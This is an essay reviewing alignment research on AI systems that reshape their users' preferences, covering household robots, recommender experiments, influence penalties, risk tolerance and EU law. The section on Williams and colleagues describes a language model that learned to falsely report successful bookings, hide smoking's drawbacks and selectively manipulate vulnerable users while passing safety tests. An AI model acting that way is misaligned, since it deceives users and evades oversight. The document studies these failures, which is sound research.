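Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences looks safest here, but it works only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would favour exposing him to conspiracy theories forever. If he then lost interest, the system would draw him back in, because it would still be serving his original preferences.

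Initial preferences can even give the system a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the assistant keeps urging him to write.

They compare eight objectives in all.

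| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The user at the start | Can lock in old preferences or push the user away from them |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Can still reward unwanted influence, as with the poet |
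| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, provided the system leaves their preferences on their natural course | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The user now, ignoring all later steps | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One version of the user, picked by the designer | Somebody has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Often allows only inaction |

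ParetoUD is their own proposal. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every possible version of the user finds it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy can improve on for one version of the user without being worse for another. This protects Bob, since his original self would veto any exposure. But suppose Diana is slumped on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she values them at −100 and 100. These are the same values as Bob's, so ParetoUD leaves her on the couch.

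Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. No objective that depends only on the numbers can do both, because the numbers are the same in both cases. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, although some readers will think the trainer should leave Diana alone too.

A defender of the real-time standard could answer that, if the numbers are right, Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his earlier horror. Carroll and colleagues respond that this relies on the contested assumption that two versions of Bob can be measured on a single scale. If the original Bob could strengthen his objection until it outweighed the conspiracy theorist's enthusiasm, the conspiracy theorist could increase his enthusiasm in turn, and so on without end.

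Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. In the laundry example, a robot that plans one week ahead chooses laundry, which earns 5 that week, over cups, which earns 1.8. But after the first week, the cups plan earns 9 a week and the laundry plan earns 5, so the incentive to change the user grows as the robot plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-way changes between two sets of preferences. Short-sighted systems, however, choose clickbait, which attracts clicks at first and later makes users trust the site less. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

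The examples are tiny, and each shows only that an objective fails in some setting. They rule out a formula that suits every setting, but the designer of a laundry robot might still find one that works acceptably for laundry. The model also can't directly represent preferences about being influenced, such as "help me to enjoy exercise" or "don't try to change my mind", which a real user could simply state.

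### What the robot has practised

An autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, might influence its user in a less obvious way, through its choice of what to practise. Its skills determine what it can offer, which may affect what people ask for. No experiment seems to have tested this with an autotelic agent, so it is an inference from how such agents learn and how people respond to tools.

Suppose the user cares three times as much about laundry as about cups, and makes requests in proportion to value multiplied by the robot's chance of success. If the robot were equally good at both, 75% of the requests would be for laundry. But if curiosity has led it to practise cups, so that it succeeds at them 90% of the time and at laundry 20% of the time, only 40% of the requests will be for laundry. A designer who used requests to set the robot's priorities would then have it practise cups even more,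 and the gap would widen.

At this stage the user's requests have changed, but their preferences may not have. A person who stops asking for laundry may still want it done. Over time the preference may change too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from several fields on how tools affect what people want by making some actions easy and others hard. It also cites findings that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Few people have firm views on how to fold a towel, so a user whose robot can fold towels only in thirds could plausibly come to prefer them that way.

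A robot that chose goals purely by learning progress would have no incentive to change its user's preferences, because its reward doesn't depend on the user. Any influence it had on them would be accidental. The incentive appears once the designer adds a reward based on the user's ratings, which is one of the main ways of making such a robot more deferential. The robot can then increase its reward by steering the user towards skills it already has. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a similar process, in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want.

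Instructions create the same incentive as ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant whose reward depends on the current instruction and which adds up its rewards across all instructions. It can therefore gain by persuading its user to give it easier instructions. The paper suggests building agents that rank outcomes only under a given sequence of instructions. When asked for laundry, the household robot would prefer sorting it well to sorting it badly, but it would have no preference between being asked for laundry and being asked for cups. Nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. It would also need adapting for an autotelic agent, which has to compare laundry with cups to decide what to practise. Perhaps the agent could make that comparison only for practice and leave it out of anything that affects what the user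 asks for.

### Measured shifts

The best measurements of how automated systems change people's views come from social media. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching had no detectable effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

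Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. If household robots affect people in a similar way, removing the robot would not necessarily restore the user's earlier preferences. But the effects of switching the algorithm on and off were measured in different groups, so nobody observed the same person's views shift and then fail to shift back. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm promoted this content *because* changing people's views increased its reward.

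Changes in behaviour alone are weaker evidence of changed preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform led to lasting changes in what users engaged with. The evidence pointed to the recommendation algorithm, which had learned from behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed people. Engagement data alone might have suggested that users' tastes had changed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) avoids this confusion by combining behavioural data with repeated surveys of attitudes. Its experiment involved 9,386 social media users and five alternative ranking algorithms. Four of the algorithms were deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes, since they were designed to reduce political polarisation.

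*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that training can produce manipulation nobody asked for. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and would rate the rest of the conversation more highly if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

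When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. An average over all users would barely have shown the problem. Mixing in safety training didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

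Simulated users are easier to exploit than many real people, and Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. The model also mostly learned to win approval by flattering or deceiving users, not by changing their lasting preferences. Still, the experiment shows that a model can quickly discover such tactics by trial and error, even after safety training.

### Penalties on influence

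If a designer can estimate how a system will change its users, training can penalise the change. The 2022 proposal from Carroll and colleagues compares the user's preferences under the system with "safe" ones, such as those the user would have developed without it. The distance between them is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at time $t$, $u_t$ is the user's preferences under the system, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the safe preferences. The formula measures how much of the user's apparent satisfaction depends on the system having changed them.

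In the laundry example, the second week of cups is worth 9 to the changed user and would have been worth 1.8 to the original one, so $D$ is 7.2. The laundry plan has a distance of zero. If the designer subtracts $\lambda D$ from the robot's score, the laundry plan scores higher over two weeks as long as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.11. Over ten weeks, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.51, because the robot has longer to benefit from the change. A penalty that works in a short trial may be too weak for a robot that plans further ahead.

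Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove their preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less. On a measure that accounted for unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The method also predicted shifts from records of past behaviour almost as well as if it had known how the simulated users' preferences really changed, but real people may be much harder to predict.

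The penalty depends on what the agent's influence is compared with. Carroll and colleagues approximate the absence of a recommender with one that picks items at random, but a robot acting at random in a kitchen is a poor approximation of having no robot. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. If the robot's paper folding inspires its user to take up origami, the distance grows just as it would if the robot had worn down the user's interest in clean clothes. Kanwal and Tran propose a budget that would allow a limited amount of influence on preferences, measured against a baseline policy. This could allow the new interest in origami, but the designer still has to choose the baseline and the limit.

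### Before or after?

All these methods require a decision about which preferences count when a person's earlier and later ones conflict. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would respect a commitment she made because she expected to be tempted, while ordering the food would respect what she wants now, when she is the one who will eat it.

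The main argument for following a person's earlier preferences is that later approval is weak evidence of good service if the system produced that approval. An assistant could soothe Alice's worries about her health until she was content with her diet, and her contentment would then count as evidence that it had served her well. The argument against is that people's preferences can change for the better. Someone who learns to love music from a teacher may have been bored by it at first, and an assistant that followed the earlier preference would have cancelled the lessons.

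The problem is easier when Alice changes her mind because she has learned something, since the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. Tan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but point out that it doesn't cover changes that leave a person no better informed, as when somebody drifts into new interests or deliberately adopts a new way of life. It also doesn't cover people who learn to want less because less is available, as the user with the clumsy laundry robot might. Averaging over the person's past, present and future selves leaves open how much weight each should have. Judging a change by how it came about seems more promising, since it could separate teaching from manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed on where to draw the line.

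Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so an assistant should treat preferences as evidence and follow the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They think developers already do something like this when they ask people to rate a language model's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, because the raters are applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally want.

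An agent's role can help determine which influences on people's preferences are acceptable, which the numbers for Bob and Diana left out. A personal trainer's job includes nudging clients to exercise, at least if they signed up for it, but a recommender's job doesn't include turning people into conspiracy theorists. A role-based standard could require the household robot to tell its user "I'm still bad at laundry, but I can practise" instead of letting the user gradually stop asking.

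But norms change too, and somebody has to choose them. Van Lier and colleagues agree that robots should follow values rather than preferences, but they argue that full alignment is impossible, partly because values evolve and because someone must decide who selects them. Tan and colleagues accept much of this. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards and AI systems to adapt as those standards evolve. Where people can't agree, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, but someone must still judge what those are.

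Robots could also influence the norms. If millions of homes had robots that stacked cups beautifully and sorted laundry badly, people might come to consider that good enough for a household robot. This would repeat the laundry example on the scale of a society. But norms usually change more slowly and publicly than one user's tastes, so people have a better chance of noticing the change and objecting.

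## What should be done about the mismatch that remains?

Most of the methods described so far try to reduce how often a robot does things people don't want. Van Lier and colleagues think this is the wrong target. They argue that nobody can fully align a robot capable of open-ended learning, so its designers should also work out which failures people can reasonably tolerate.

### Is full alignment impossible?

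They consider two routes to full alignment. One is to build a robot that makes genuine moral choices. They doubt that anyone can do this, since it might require something like consciousness. A robot that chose its own values also might not choose ours. The other is to encode values in the robot or teach them to it, which raises four problems.

One problem is deciding who chooses the robot's values. Not everyone the robot affects can take part, so somebody has to choose for the rest. The household robot's user may be happy for it to run the washing machine at midnight, but the neighbour downstairs may not. Another problem is deciding which values to include. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts, such as "finish the laundry" and "never make noise at night". Values also change over time, and they come with background assumptions and exceptions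 that are hard to encode. For example, a ban on touching the medicine cabinet presumably doesn't apply if the cabinet is falling off the wall.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible". Their case for practical impossibility is convincing, but theoretical impossibility doesn't follow from their premises. They argue only that the people in charge *might* overlook somebody's view, or that values *might* change without anyone updating the robot, which doesn't show that every attempt at alignment must fail.

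Whether full alignment is impossible in theory depends on what "full alignment" means. Satisfying everybody is impossible when two residents want the same jumper washed differently. Their disagreement is no obstacle, though, if alignment means following a procedure they both accept, such as asking the jumper's owner. The closest result to a proof of impossibility is from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who show that watching people can't reveal how much they dislike an option they never choose. But that applies to a robot that only watches, and the household robot can also ask.

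The rest of their case needs only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out failures before the robot goes into use. They also point out that a closely aligned robot can still do something unacceptable. Suppose one robot does what its user wants in 99.9% of sessions but leaves the medicine cabinet open in the rest, while another does what its user wants in 95% and washes wool with cotton in the rest. The first is better aligned by this measure, but a family with a toddler should prefer the second.

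### Which risks are tolerable?

Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builders limit the height of the equipment and put something soft underneath. Van Lier and colleagues call the risk that remains after such precautions residual risk, a term from the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST asks organisations to document and monitor this risk and compare it with a stated tolerance, but deliberately leaves organisations, communities and regulators to set that tolerance. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions for setting it.

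The risk must be *limited*. Whether it is depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. Frequent mistakes with socks may be tolerable, but a small chance of a child swallowing pills is not. Minor risks can also add up.

The risk must be *justified*, and whether it is depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. The household robot's user might accept a risk that falls mainly on a visiting grandchild. Van Lier and colleagues stress that people's acceptance of a technology doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable, because those people may lack information or realistic alternatives.

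The judgement must also remain *modifiable*. One example is playground equipment that now burns children because summers have become hotter. Similarly, a robot that was safe enough for a couple may need a new assessment when they have a baby.

These conditions are sensible, but somebody still has to decide how limited is limited enough and whose objections count. The problem of who chooses may be easier to settle in this form, since people who disagree about how a home should run can often agree that pills shouldn't end up on the floor.

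### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act uses the same idea. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a high-risk AI system's residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and control those they can't eliminate. Van Lier and colleagues note that the act doesn't fully settle how to judge what is acceptable, and want their conditions to help with that judgment.

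The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to certain other EU safety laws.

Article 9 may never apply directly to the household robot. The amendment exempts machinery from it and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. The law firm SKW Schwarz says humanoid robots generally count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), but it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment.

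A laundry robot sold as a domestic appliance might therefore be exempt from both sets of requirements, though it would still have to meet the ordinary safety rules for such equipment. Inside Privacy's *When Is a Safety Component of Radio Equipment a High-Risk AI System* argues that AI built into radio equipment to protect people's physical safety does not count as high-risk. *Physical AI*, an overview by another law firm, CMS, described the classification of robots as still unsettled in June 2026 and expected final guidelines from the Commission by the end of the year.

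The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), suits an autotelic robot badly even where it applies. It requires a manufacturer to assess hazards from a machine's changing behaviour only if they are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. The control system must also keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space". The limit on movement is easy to apply, since a robot that can't enter the bathroom can't open a cabinet there, but a robot told to learn as much as possible has no defined task in the usual sense.

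Compensation is uncertain too. CMS reports that revised EU liability rules, which Germany must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software and AI as products and make manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of fault. But when a robot has kept learning since its owner bought it, it is hard to say what counts as a defect or when the defect arose.

### Four stages before the robot is at home

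Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots gradually, as a social experiment that people can change or stop. The household robot would go through four stages.

1. In *system alignment*, developers test whether the robot works reliably and whether its appearance gives people the right idea of its abilities. If it looks like a person but its arm reaches much higher than a person's, the user might put the pills on a high shelf and think them safe. The developers should shorten the arm or demonstrate its reach.
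2. In *context alignment*, a group that includes specialists, regulators, ethicists and people with a stake in the outcome lists what could go wrong in a particular setting. The group can approve the robot, reject it or set conditions, such as a lock on the medicine cabinet. It can also send the robot back to the developers.
3. In *normative alignment*, the robot learns on the job in an organisation. It might start in one room of a care home's laundry and gradually get access to others. Staff and residents decide which of its learned behaviours are acceptable and phase out the rest. This produces an "authorised envelope", which limits what the robot may learn later.
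4. In *individual alignment*, the robot moves into a private home and learns what its user wants within that envelope. If it malfunctions, a monitoring team can remove it and insurance can pay for the damage. Some specialised robots might require a licence, as some exotic pets do.

Google DeepMind's AutoRT trial resembled the third stage in some ways, since its robots worked in office buildings under close supervision. But van Lier and colleagues report no trial of the framework itself, and they do not specify who would oversee the stages or which laws would enforce them.

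The framework partly answers the question of who may set a robot's values. Developers, experts and organisations set the outer limits, and the user chooses within them. This protects third parties, because a user can't teach the robot anything already ruled out as harmful to others. But it also gives strangers a lot of power over what happens in somebody's home. If the care home decides that robots shouldn't handle medicines, the user can't override that, just as with a hardwired ban. Somebody could update these limits, but van Lier and colleagues don't say who could demand this, or whose view should prevail when staff and residents disagree.

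### Can anyone anticipate what the robot will learn?

The stages work only if people can roughly predict what the robot might do. Van Lier and colleagues think people can, because they already live with animals that don't share human values. Nobody knows exactly what a dog will do next, but its body, its past and its surroundings limit what it might do, and people adjust to those limits.

The argument is strongest for a robot's body, since a robot without an arm won't open the cabinet whatever it learns. It is weaker for skills, because the arm that sorts socks can also turn a latch. People also know from long experience what dogs can learn, but an autotelic robot may acquire a skill that no robot of its kind has had before.

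A trial in an organisation can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in every 1,000 weeks of use, and a care home tests 20 robots for 26 weeks (the numbers are invented). That makes 520 robot-weeks, so the probability that the trial reveals nothing is

$$0.999^{520} \approx 0.59$$

If 100,000 homes then bought the robot, there would be about 100 dangerous incidents a week. The calculation also assumes that homes are like the care home. If the laundry there has no medicine cabinet, the trial won't show what the robot does when it finds one.

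Defining the authorised envelope as a list of what the robot may learn rules out unforeseen skills, while defining it as a list of prohibitions leaves the same gap as penalties in the Purpose framework. Van Lier and colleagues don't specify which kind of list they mean. A designer could use both, with a short list of permitted activities near medicines or children and a list of prohibitions everywhere else.

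### Making the robot kind

A different approach is to change what the robot finds rewarding. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) argues that curiosity could lead an AI system into unsafe territory simply because the territory is new. Training the system on human approval might then make it appear considerate without changing what drives it. Hewson proposes adding kindness, defined as maximising somebody else's reward, as another intrinsic motivation.

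The system can't observe another person's reward, so it uses its own as a substitute. Hewson describes the method for a language model in conversation:

1. The model replies to a person's message.
2. It then writes the reply that it expects from the person.
3. The algorithm swaps the names in the conversation, so that the person's messages appear to be the model's own.
4. It calculates the reward that the model would have received in the person's place, and trains the model to increase it.

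That reward has two parts:

$$r = R_{\text{approval}}(\text{person's predicted reply}) + R_{\text{intrinsic}}(\text{model's reply})$$

The first part is the score the person's predicted reply would get from the system used to train the model on human approval. The second is the intrinsic reward, such as curiosity, that the model would get from receiving its own reply.

Hewson gives the algorithm but no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that it makes a model kinder. The formula also gives reason to doubt that it would, because a high approval score means that human raters would like the person's message, not that the person is well off. And because the same model writes both sides of the conversation, training might teach it to imagine people who write better replies rather than to treat people better.

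Hewson admits that the model has to assume that other people share its preferences. This is a particularly bad assumption for an autotelic agent. If the household robot gets its reward from learning progress, it would infer that its user also enjoys getting better at difficult tasks. It might then try to help by leaving the most awkward laundry for the user to practise on.

Defining altruism without reference to the other person's reward has its own problems. Hewson mentions earlier work by Franzmeyer and colleagues that defines it as maximising the number of states another individual could reach. By that definition, unlocking the medicine cabinet for a toddler might count as altruistic, even though it puts the child in danger.

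### Limits or motives?

Kindness could help in situations that no expert group foresaw. If the household robot found pills on the floor, concern for the toddler would give it a reason to keep the child away, even if nobody had written a rule about this. But Hewson's version covers only the person the model is talking to, and Hewson notes that this person might ask for something that harms an unseen third party. The toddler would be such a third party.

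Further learning could also make the robot less kind. Even if the designer fixes the formula for kindness, the network that estimates what people want keeps changing, and practice at other tasks could make its estimates worse. Hewson doesn't say how much kindness should count relative to curiosity, and Al-Husaini and Rolf's simulations showed how badly a simple sum of curiosity and other rewards can turn out. A robot that maximised its user's reward could also gain by changing what the user finds rewarding.

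A lock on the cabinet, by contrast, works whatever the robot's motives are, and the owner can check that it is shut. External limits are therefore the better choice for preventing serious harms at present, although nobody has tested the staged framework as a whole. Developers could combine the two approaches by building in some form of kindness and using the early stages to find out whether it changes what the robot does.

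Approval before the robot enters a home can't be enough, because an autotelic robot may learn something new at any time afterwards. One way to keep the judgement modifiable would be to reassess the robot when it gains a new skill. The robot already estimates its competence in order to choose goals, so it could report when it starts to succeed at something outside the tested set, and stop practising it until a person has approved. Approval could be automatic for paper folding, but for latches the monitoring team would have to check what the robot can now open, preferably before its success rate gets very high.
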